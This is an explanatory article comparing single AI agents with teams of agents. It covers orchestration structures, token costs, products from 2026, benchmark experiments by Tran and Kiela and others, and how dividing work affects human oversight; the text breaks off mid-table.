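# Many Focused AI Agents or One General Agent: Productivity and Human Oversight

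## What is meant by one agent and by many?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Current agents can search the web, write and test software, and work on one task for days. A person can give a large task to a single agent or divide it among several that work in parallel, often each with its own speciality. The choice affects the quality, cost and speed of the work. It also affects how well a person can follow the work and stop it when something goes wrong.

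### The loop and its memory

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function that an ordinary program can run on the model's behalf, such as a web search, a file edit or a piece of code. The model writes a request for a tool. The program around it, which developers call the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and so on until it produces a final answer or hits a limit. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this meaning after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter. (Many people in business still use the word for a software replacement for an employee, which is a different idea.)

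Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = E(*a*ₜ),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = f(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the history at step *t*, which starts as just the task. The model's decision rule π uses that history to choose an action *a*ₜ, the environment E returns an observation *o*ₜ, and f appends both to the history. Unless the agent has a separate memory store, *h* contains everything it has learned about the task so far.

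A program that calls a model several times is not necessarily an agent in this sense. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the calls in advance. The distinction matters for interpreting the research, because much of it compares "teams" on short questions that need no interaction with an environment. Kim and colleagues warn that such tests may give misleading guidance about when collaboration helps.

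The history cannot grow forever, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is called the context window, and instructions, tool results and the model's own replies all count toward it. It is measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of a model from September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, or a little under 800,000 words.

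A model may not use all of a large context window equally well. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot". One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. This makes room but loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### One task, done two ways

The rest of this section uses an example from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from June 2025. The task is to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

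A single agent searches for one company, opens a page, picks out the names and goes on to the next company. Every page it opens stays in its history. If the pages for one company come to 10,000 tokens, twenty companies would fill a context window of 200,000 tokens, the size of the lead agent's window in Anthropic's account. The sector contains several dozen companies. When Anthropic tried the task with a single agent, it searched slowly, one query after another, and failed to find the answer.

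In the other version, a lead agent, called the orchestrator, draws up a plan, starts several helpers, called subagents, and gives each of them a batch of companies. Each subagent runs its own loop in its own context window, reads its own pages and sends back only a list of names, so the orchestrator never has to read the pages itself. The orchestrator merges the lists and, if there are gaps, starts another round. Anthropic's team found the correct answers this way.

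Anthropic picked this single case as an illustration, so it shows how a team can succeed but very little about how often. The case is also out of date, because a context window of a million tokens holds a hundred companies at the same assumed 10,000 tokens each, and lack of room would no longer be the deciding factor.

In a single-agent system, one model instance (a running copy of a model, with its own history) does all the reasoning and acting in one continuous loop. A multi-agent system has two or more instances with separate contexts that exchange messages or share files to finish a task. Each instance counts as a separate agent, so ten running copies of the same model are ten agents.

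An agent that rereads its list of directors and corrects a mistake is still one agent, because the review happens in the same loop and draws on the same history. Kim and colleagues say this explicitly, and they say the same of tool use, so an agent that opens five company websites at once is also one agent. But if a second instance receives the finished list without the history that led to it and checks the names afresh, there are two agents.

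According to Kim and colleagues, a team of agents loses context by dividing the work. A single agent has its whole history available at every step, whereas the members of a team must compress their findings into messages. If a subagent reports a director's name but omits that the page was three years old, the lead agent cannot take the page's age into account.

In June 2025, two AI developers disagreed publicly about using teams of agents. Anthropic reported that its team of research agents had outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal evaluation. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised against such teams because agents that cannot see each other's work make conflicting decisions. The two companies were partly discussing different jobs, research and coding, and Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks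 have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

### Parallel, specialised and separate

People who recommend "many agents" may mean that the work is done in parallel, that it is specialised, or that it is done in separate contexts. Anthropic's research team had at least parallel work and separate contexts. Each of the three can occur without the others, so a benefit that comes from one is not an argument for the rest.

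A single agent can do work in parallel. Each subagent in Anthropic's research system called three or more tools at a time, and all the results went into that subagent's history.

Specialised work can also stay inside one agent. A specialised agent is one whose instructions, tools, permissions, model or training narrow it to one kind of work. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes an agent only by its model, instructions and tools, and observes that in most teams every agent uses the same model. A single agent using that model can then play every role in turn within one conversation. The resulting transcripts have the same probability distribution as the team's under certain conditions, chiefly that tools behave predictably and that the order of the roles depends only on the visible history.

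In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) replaced small teams of agents with a single agent. In one such team, one agent broke a problem into steps, another solved it and a third verified the solution. Li turned these roles into "skills", sets of instructions that the single agent carries out itself, so that one call to the model GPT-4o-mini replaced three or four. Across three sets of questions, accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points, and token use fell by 54 per cent on average. The questions were short and the model was small, so the result does not carry over to work that lasts for days, but it does show that dividing work into roles does not always require separate agents.

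Finally, agents can have separate contexts without working in parallel or specialising. Yan writes that in June 2025 the main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would start a subagent to answer a question and wait for it to finish. The only benefit was keeping the subagent's research out of the main agent's history, which is useful on a long task.

The table applies the three properties to the list of directors.

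| Arrangement | Parallel | Specialised | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent opens five company websites at once | Yes | No | No |
| One agent follows its instructions for finding names, then a different set for checking them | No | Yes | No |
| A lead agent hands over one company at a time to a general helper and waits | No | No | Yes |
| Five identical helpers take a batch of companies each | Yes | No | Yes |
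| One helper finds all the names, then another checks them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Finders and checkers work at the same time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single agent cannot faithfully reproduce some teams. Li lists those whose members must produce independent attempts, hold information that the others may not see, pursue opposed aims or have different capabilities, for example because they run on different models. One borderline case is the "forked" subagent that Claude Code can start, which inherits a copy of the whole conversation, so the two contexts begin identical and then diverge.

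### A team, or one person with many sessions

"Ten agents" can also describe two different ways of working. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, part of the Claude Code documentation, covers both. In an agent team, several sessions work on one project under a lead, sharing a task list and exchanging messages. Agent view is a screen on which one person starts and follows sessions that may be unrelated. Anthropic gives the example of a bug fix, a review of proposed code and an investigation of a test that sometimes fails. The person does something else until a session has a result or needs input.

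Ten subagents compiling one list of directors must cover every company, avoid doing the same one twice and agree on whether to count a director who has just resigned. The tokens, time and errors that come from dividing the work this way are its coordination overhead. Ten unrelated sessions have almost none, but they are limited by the attention of one person, who receives ten sets of questions and must remember each time what the session was for.

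Whether the results have to fit together is a better test for telling one agent from many than how the software is set up, since Claude Code sessions that a person has started separately can now message one another.

The number of agents is also not very informative by itself. *Claude Fable 5.2*, an Anthropic product page from November 2026, advertises a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, all of which may be serving one person's request. Willison quotes Boris Mann's May 2026 remark that "11 AI agents" is about as informative as "11 browser tabs".

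### Four measures of productivity

Claims that a team is "more productive" can refer to the success rate, the tokens spent, the wall-clock time or the human hours, and one of these can improve while another gets worse. For example, suppose the index task involves sixty companies with ten directors each, or 600 names in all.

The success rate is the share of tasks completed correctly, and it depends on what the tester accepts as correct. If the request was for every board member, a list with 590 correct names can be scored as 98 per cent right or as a failure. The standard is sometimes lower than the word "accuracy" suggests. Li reports 100 per cent accuracy for both the team and the single agent on a set of programming exercises, but the test checked only whether the code had valid syntax, and such code can still fail to do its job.

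Token counts measure computation and, roughly, cost. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) estimates that teams of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. Two systems that use the same number of tokens can still have very different bills, because the price depends on the kind of token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, but only $0.20 per million for input cached from an earlier call.

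Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a task to its end, however many agents are working. At five minutes per company, a single agent takes five hours to cover the sixty companies. Ten subagents take half an hour, plus the time for planning and merging, but they don't save any tokens.

Anthropic has made two statements about speed that are compatible because they use different baselines. In 2025 it wrote that running subagents and tools in parallel had cut research time by up to 90 per cent for complex queries, compared with its own early agents, which searched sequentially. In 2026 it wrote that teams often take longer overall than single agents, but the single agent in that comparison does much less work in total.

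Human hours are the time people spend setting the task, answering questions, and checking and repairing the result. Checking a list of 600 names at one minute each takes ten hours, whether the list took five hours or thirty minutes to produce.

### Oversight as three abilities

Oversight is a person's ability to know what agents are doing, judge the work, and correct or stop it in time. Suppose one of the subagents relies on an old web page and names a director who has since left. Someone has to notice the old page among all the others and judge whether the name is wrong, which may mean finding the company's latest filing. They must also be able to correct or stop the subagent before the list goes to whoever asked for it. A person who reads only the lead agent's conversation can't notice the old page, because it never appears there.

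The literature on oversight makes a similar division. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening, and adds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. The European Union's AI Act has similar requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), the people in charge must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and bring the system to a safe halt.

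*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds two conditions that concern only the overseer, who needs self-control and fitting intentions as well as access to the relevant knowledge and the power to change the outcome. Someone who could catch the outdated page but is unwilling to look is not an effective overseer.

Putting a person in the loop therefore ensures less oversight than it seems to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that developers measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter. The four measures of productivity also leave out oversight. Human hours are the most misleading of the four, because they fall both when agents need less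 correction and when the person has stopped reading.

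## How are teams of agents organised?

A lead agent that hands batches of companies to subagents is one way to organise a team. Kim and colleagues compare four structures, which differ in who can message whom and how the team reaches its answer. The choice of members is separate, so four identical agents and four specialists can be organised the same way.

### Four structures

Suppose again that a team is compiling the list of directors, and one agent relies on an old web page and names a director who has since left.

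Independent agents have no contact with one another. Each sends its result to an aggregator. In Kim and colleagues' version, the aggregator joins the results end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so the departed director goes into the final list. Kim and colleagues chose this design to find out what parallel work achieves without error correction, so their results describe a rather weak form of the structure. A designer could instead give each company to three agents and keep only the names that at least two of them returned. That would catch some of the errors, at about three times the cost.

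A central orchestrator sends or receives every message. It divides the task, reads what the subagents return and decides whether to accept a result, override it or ask for more work. If it compares the list with the company's latest filing, it can spot the departed director and have the subagent redo the work. The orchestrator's own mistakes are harder to catch. If it leaves a company out of the plan, no subagent can notice, because each one sees only its own batch.

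In a team of peers, every agent can message every other and none is in charge. Each agent works on the problem, then reads the others' answers and revises its own for a set number of debate rounds. The team's answer is the one they agree on. An agent that has read a newer page can object if another names the departed director. But this requires at least two agents to look at the same company, so peers have to duplicate some work to check it.

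The hybrid keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct channels between subagents. Two subagents can agree on how to treat a director who resigned last week, though the orchestrator still makes the final decision. Both the other subagents and the orchestrator can now catch an error, but the agents also exchange more messages that they could misunderstand.

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their experiments by type, and the results mostly fit this picture. The rate of context omissions, in which an agent fails to use something the team has already established, was 24.1 per cent for independent agents, which is within the range for single agents. It was 11.2 per cent for peers and 8.3 per cent under an orchestrator. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8 per cent under an orchestrator, 3.2 per cent among peers and 12.4 per cent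 in the hybrid.

They also report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a central orchestrator, with a single agent at 1. The factor estimates, from the tokens in the agents' transcripts, the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not compare the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63 per cent of their tasks and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of only 1.2. It is also unclear what 17.2 means for independent agents, which exchange no messages and, by the same paper's count, had no coordination failures. The failure rates support a more modest conclusion, that independent agents did worst and the other three team structures were within three percentage points of one another.

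### What each structure costs

A simple way to compare costs is to count model calls. Let *k* be the number of steps each agent takes, at one call per step, and *n* the number of agents. A single agent makes about *k* calls, and *n* independent agents make *nk*. If an orchestrator uses all its subagents in each of *r* rounds, the total is *rnk*. Peers that debate for *d* rounds make *dnk* calls.

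The table shows these values for ten steps, four agents and three rounds of either kind. It excludes the few calls the orchestrator or aggregator makes itself.

| Structure | Who exchanges messages | Who decides | Model calls | Example | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent | *k* | 10 | 0 |
| Independent agents | Each agent with the aggregator | Nobody; the outputs are joined | *nk* | 40 | 4 |
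| Central orchestrator | Each subagent with the orchestrator | The orchestrator | *rnk* | 120 | 4 |
| Peers | Everyone with everyone | The group, by consensus | *dnk* | 120 | 6 |
| Hybrid, with one peer round | Each subagent with the orchestrator and some others | The orchestrator | (*r* + *p*)*nk* | 160 | 5 to 10 |

The *p* in the last row is the number of rounds in which subagents consult each other directly. Kim and colleagues give two expressions for the hybrid. In the table's expression, a peer round counts as another full round of work for every agent. In the other, roughly *rnk* + *r* + *p*, it counts as a single extra call, which gives 124 instead of 160. Which is more accurate depends on how much work the agents do when they consult each other.

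The number of calls is a poor measure of waiting time, because the four agents work in parallel. Independent agents finish after ten steps, like the single agent. A team with an orchestrator goes through three rounds of ten steps, so it makes twelve times as many calls as the single agent but takes about three times as long.

All of this assumes that every agent takes ten steps, regardless of its share of the task. That is reasonable for a debate, where every agent works on the whole problem. It overstates the steps needed for the list of directors, where a subagent with a quarter of the companies should need about a quarter of the steps. If one agent needs 40 steps for the full list, four independent agents with ten steps each make the same 40 calls and finish in a quarter of the time.

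Kim and colleagues held the total budget equal in their experiments and gave each member of a team fewer steps, so the measured differences were smaller than the expressions suggest. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents 11.4, peers 26.1, a team with a central orchestrator 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3. With the budget fixed, more turns leave less room for reasoning in each one.

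The number of message channels matters more as the team grows. An orchestrator needs one channel to each subagent, so *n* subagents form a star with *n* channels. In a full network, each of *n* agents connects to *n* − 1 others, and each channel joins two agents, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels. Ten agents in a full network therefore need 45 channels, compared with 10 for ten subagents in a star, and a hundred agents need 4,950, compared with 100. The number of messages to read also grows. If every agent in a full network writes to all the others once in each of three rounds, four agents read 36 messages in total and ten agents read 270.

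The star has a limit too, because one agent has to read every report. A thousand subagents that each return 500 tokens would fill about half of a million-token context window in a single round.

### Inside Anthropic's Research system

In the system that found the directors, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent coordinates the other agents. When a user asks a question, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. The system cut off any text that did not fit in that window, so without the saved copy the lead agent could lose the plan during a long investigation.

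The lead usually starts three to five subagents at once. Each begins with short, broad searches and then narrows them. After each result, the subagent assesses how good the source is and what is still missing. If the combined findings leave gaps, the lead can revise its plan and start another round.

Once the lead agent has enough material, it passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which finds the passage in the documents that supports each claim in the draft report. The user then receives the report with its citations.

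In terms of the cost expressions, the lead chooses *n* and *r* as it goes along, so nobody knows the bill in advance. Early versions chose badly. They started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and the agents distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic's engineers concluded that agents are poor judges of how much effort a question deserves, and they wrote a scale into the lead's instructions:

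- For a simple fact, use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- For a direct comparison, use 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, which comes to between 20 and 60 calls.
- For complex research, use more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

These rules are part of a prompt, so they guide the lead agent but don't guarantee that it will follow them. The engineers also found that small changes to the lead agent could unexpectedly alter the subagents' behaviour.

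The lead agent started a set of subagents and waited for all of them to finish before doing anything else, which created a bottleneck that better instructions could not remove. If four subagents finish in five minutes and the fifth takes twenty, four sets of results go unused for fifteen minutes. During that time the lead can't redirect the slow subagent, even if the other results have already made its search pointless. Anthropic accepted the delay because waiting keeps coordination simple. A lead that acted on each result as it arrived might change the plan while some subagents were still following the old one.

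### What an orchestrator has to pass on

A new subagent normally has no access to the conversation that led to its task. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

They concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries to its task. For the list of directors, "find the directors of these six companies" provides little beyond the objective. A better instruction would specify the date for which the list must be correct and tell the subagent to use each company's latest filing. It would also state that other agents are covering the remaining companies, and require the address and date of the page where each name was found.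 The lead agent could then see when a page was old and order a second check.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* gives an example prompt for a security review. The prompt includes the folder to examine, the kinds of weakness to look for, the form of the report, and the type of cookie in which the application keeps its login tokens. A lead agent that has worked on the project for an hour knows about the cookie and could easily forget to mention it, and a reviewer that doesn't know about it may waste time or raise a false alarm.

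The user may also have to specify some of this. OpenAI advises users of Codex, its coding agent, to say how to divide the work, whether to wait for every subagent before continuing, and what kind of summary to return.

Information also gets lost when a subagent reports back to the main agent. In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic describes a customer support agent that needs details of an order. A subagent reads the order history, which runs to more than 2,000 tokens, and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs, such as the order's status and date of purchase. This works well as long as the main agent asked for the right details. If the customer's problem turns out to depend on something else they bought, the main agent won't see that purchase in the summary, even though it was in the history.

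Each further handoff repeats the risk, and Anthropic compares the result to a game of telephone. In one of its experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer working on the same software used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work. Anthropic advises dividing a task where each part can be done with little knowledge of the others. For example, different agents can research Asian and European markets, but the agent that writes a new feature should also write its tests, because it knows why the code looks the way it does.

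Not everything a summary omits is a loss. OpenAI's *Subagents* argues that test logs and exploration notes bury the useful information when they pile up in the main conversation. The low rate of context omissions under an orchestrator in Kim and colleagues' experiments also suggests that summaries can leave material out without harm. But the subagent has to choose what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter, so it helps to keep the full material available, as several recent products do.

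### Products of late 2026

Most products in which agents start other agents use a star structure, with one main agent coordinating the others. In Codex and ChatGPT Work, the main agent starts the subagents, relays further instructions, waits for all the results and merges them. Users normally have to ask for subagents, but at the Ultra setting, ChatGPT can delegate without being asked.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a similar arrangement in Managed Agents, a service for developers. The lead can have up to 25 subagent threads at a time, and its subagents cannot delegate further. After a subagent reports, its thread stays available with all its earlier turns, so the lead can ask about details that the summary left out.

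Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, launched a larger star-shaped team in September 2026. Robbins and Lindh explain in *Introducing Projects* that a coordinator directs up to thousands of subagents and writes no code itself, which leaves it free to respond to the user at any time. The agents record what they learn in files that every machine in the project shares. If one agent works out how to test a service, later agents can read the instructions without the coordinator having to repeat them.

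Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* describes a relaunch of the company's own Projects feature along the same lines. The user works in one coordinating conversation, which splits the work into parallel threads. Anthropic says every thread starts with the project's files, instructions and memory. On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Brings Redesigned Claude Projects to Team and Enterprise Plans* reported that the beta version was reaching business customers.

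Agent teams in Claude Code are a hybrid, because they have a lead but teammates can also message one another. A lock on the shared task list prevents two teammates from claiming the same task. Files have no such lock, so two teammates who edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. Anthropic therefore advises giving each teammate its own files. It also recommends starting with three to five teammates, even for fifteen independent tasks. The feature is experimental and off by default.

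A user can also make such a team behave more like peers. One of Anthropic's suggested prompts asks five teammates to investigate different explanations for a bug and try to disprove each other's. The reasoning is that a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation. Claude Code sessions that a person started separately can also pass findings to one another, which Anthropic calls cross-session messaging. This is even closer to a team of peers because there is no lead agent. The person decides what to do with the results.

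Two other arrangements help when the orchestrator has too much to read. In one, a program coordinates the agents instead. In Managed Agents, the lead agent can write what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, which runs many agents in phases and passes results from one phase to the next without adding them to the lead's context. For example, one agent might read each contract in a large collection, and another might then check it for anything the first missed. The lead stays free to talk to the user, but it can't send follow-up questions to the agents in the workflow, and the program can adapt only in ways the lead foresaw.

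The other structure is a tree, in which orchestrators report to a higher orchestrator. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes one built from Claude Code sessions that message each other. Groth is the only person at a software company. Each product or area of work has an orchestrator, which gives every bug fix or new feature to a separate agent. A higher orchestrator sends new work to the right area, follows up on stalled work and writes Groth a digest every morning.

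If each orchestrator in a tree like this has ten agents below it, two levels are enough for a hundred workers, and nobody has to read more than ten reports. However, each level adds another summary. A problem one of Groth's agents has may pass through that agent's report, the area orchestrator's report and the digest before Groth reads about it. The original session remains visible, but Groth needs a reason to open it.

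## Are the gains due to teamwork or to extra computation?

The team of research agents that beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent in Anthropic's June 2025 test also used far more tokens. A single agent given as many tokens might have done just as well. Researchers try to settle this by comparing a single agent with a team allowed the same amount of computation.

### What the 90.2 per cent leaves open

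That test compared a single agent running Claude Opus 4 with a team that used Claude Opus 4 as its lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents. Anthropic published the difference but neither score. If the 90.2 per cent difference is a relative gain, the single agent scored at most about 53 per cent, because 1.902 times a higher score would exceed 100.

In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find information, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95 per cent. Anthropic's engineers concluded that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve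 the problem.

The 80 per cent figure is a correlation, though, so it doesn't prove that one agent with four times the tokens would have matched the team. In 2025 a single agent would have struggled to use that many tokens because it had only one context window, whereas five subagents each had their own.

An agent that compacts its history can now keep working long after its context window would have filled up. In the system card for the later model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.73 per cent on BrowseComp for the best single agent and 86.57 per cent for a team. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, Claude Opus 5 beat that team's score in July 2026, reaching 90.8 per cent as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. BrowseComp is a different test from the internal one of 2025, so these scores don't show how much of the 90.2 per cent gain would remain today.

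Whether a team is worth its tokens also depends on how much a completed task is worth. Let the cost of one chat be one unit, and suppose that a single agent completes 40 per cent of tasks at 4 units per task, while a team completes 76 per cent at 15 units per task. (Both success rates are invented.) Each success then costs 4 / 0.40 = 10 units with the single agent and 15 / 0.76 = 19.7 units with the team. Over a hundred tasks, the team costs 1,100 units more and completes 36 more tasks, or about 31 units per additional success. If a completed task is worth 100 units, the team is the better choice even though its average cost per success is nearly twice as high.

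The user could also run the single agent again. If attempts succeed independently and someone can recognise a correct result, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent and uses at most 12 units, which beats the team. But if the agent fails the same tasks every time, for example because the material doesn't fit in its context window, three attempts still complete only 40 per cent of tasks.

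### One agent against five teams

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single model and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Prompts and final answers did not count towards the budget. This favours the teams, since their agents could read one another's messages without using any of it.

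The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required the model to connect several facts. Tran and Kiela used only the MuSiQue questions with four such steps. The models had no search tools, so this was a test of reasoning and memory. The five designs were:

- Sequential: a planner divides the question into ordered steps, and each worker does one step and passes on the result.
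- Subtasks: a planner divides the question into independent parts, which workers answer in parallel.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- Debate: two debaters answer the question and then criticise each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, a further call turned the results into a final answer. Tran and Kiela ran everything on Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

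| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

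Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in any design.

The single agent's lead over the best team shrinks from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 points at 10,000. But the budgets were caps, and the single agent often stopped well short of them. With a cap of 10,000 on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 4,465 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble. So the teams in the bottom rows nearly caught up by using several times as many tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how a single agent would do if it actually used 10,000.

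At a cap of 1,000 tokens, the number of tokens used by single agents and teams was closer. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 scored 26.0 per cent alone with 916 tokens and 22.4 per cent in a debate with 1,000. DeepSeek scored 40.7 per cent alone with 519 tokens, and its best team scored 33.4 per cent with 1,000.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less favourable to the single agent than the paper's summary suggests. On MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget, and by 3 to 5 points at all but the smallest. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the single agent scored 60.0 per cent, while the sequential team and debate each scored 66.0, and their confidence intervals do not overlap the single agent's. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.8 and debate scored 45.8. These intervals do not overlap either, but the one printed for debate (46.1 to 47.7) does not contain debate's score,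 so it may be wrong.

Tran and Kiela attribute such gains largely to faults in how Google's interface enforces budgets. Gemini's thinking budget is a guide, which the model can exceed. With a requested budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, the interface reported 84 tokens for the single agent and 317 for the debate. This difference helps explain why debate scored 64.9 per cent and the single agent 36.8.

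This explanation works less well at 500 tokens, where the interface reported 494 thinking tokens for the single agent and 315 for the debate. The debate nevertheless produced more visible reasoning, with 481 words compared with 261 for the single agent. Tran and Kiela distrust the reported counts. In one case, the interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 251 words of reasoning were visible. The rest may be reasoning that the interface doesn't show.

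Neither count is reliable, so it's hard to say whether Gemini's teams won through teamwork or extra computation. The two open models are better evidence because Tran and Kiela could enforce a hard cap on them. With those models, the single agent clearly won on MuSiQue and was about level with the best teams on FRAMES.

Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering also closed part of the gap. On MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9 to 45.5 per cent, compared with 47.0 for debate. Some of the benefit of a team may therefore come from making the model think for longer.

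The team answered some questions correctly that the single agent got wrong. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both alone and as a sequential team, 124 only alone and 72 only as a team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it away from the question. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 39 per cent, compared with 33 for the single agent.

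### Can messages add information?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team computes from *C*. The mutual information I(*Y*;*C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that if *M* depends only on *C* and chance, then

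I(*Y*;*C*) ≥ I(*Y*;*M*).

Anyone who has *C* can produce *M* from it and then do whatever the recipient of *M* would have done, so the lowest error rate achievable with *C* can't be higher than the lowest achievable with *M*.

The list of company directors shows how leaving the age of a page out of a message can lead to more errors. Suppose half the names come from current pages and are 98 per cent correct, while the other half come from old pages and are 40 per cent correct. An agent that knows the dates can accept the names from current pages and reject the rest, and it will be wrong about 21 per cent of all the names. A lead agent that receives only the names can do no better than accept them all, and it will be wrong about 31 per cent. If the subagents include the dates in their messages, the lead agent can also reduce its error rate to 21 per cent.

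The theorem is correct, but the argument needs two further premises before it applies to real agents. One is that the single agent makes perfect use of *C*. A 200-digit number completely determines its prime factors, so in the theorem's sense anyone who has the number has all the information about them, but finding them can still be very hard. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same context, and points out that it doesn't show whether a debate or a vote works better when both use the same number of tokens. Real models do better with more computation on the same information, and exchanging messages is one way to add computation.

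The inequality also applies to a single agent's own reasoning. Its thinking tokens are computed from the prompt, so they can't add information about the answer, yet models answer better after thinking. So we can't use the inequality to predict whether the next thousand tokens will help more in one agent's reasoning or in a message to another agent.

The argument also assumes that the team sees only *C*. Subagents that search the web violate this assumption. If they find new documents *D*, their messages depend on both *C* and *D*, and can easily contain more information about the answer than *C* does. The subagents in Anthropic's test searched the web in this way, so the theorem doesn't contradict the result.

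But a single agent can search too. If it finds the same documents, its context contains both *C* and *D*, and the inequality I(*Y*;*C*,*D*) ≥ I(*Y*;*M*) holds again. Any advantage from subagents must then come from documents that a single agent would not have found within its limits, could not have fit in its context window, or would not have used well.

In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, agents did much worse when information was divided among them than when one agent had it all. Five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw clues that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also had some private clues that favoured the right one. After a debate, the group chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the clues was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604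 for the debate. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6 per cent of cases. Agents running a stronger model might share more, but they would still have to do so to match one agent with all the clues.

### When one agent loses track

The best theoretical reason to divide the work is that models use long contexts imperfectly. Let *C̃* be the part of the context that a single agent effectively uses. The theorem guarantees that *M* is no more informative than *C*, but *M* may be more informative than *C̃*. Several agents that each read a short text carefully could together lose less information than one agent that reads a long text badly.

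Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging Qwen3's reasoning text before the model answered. They used MuSiQue questions and a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens.

| Damage to the reasoning text | Single agent (%) | Sequential team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
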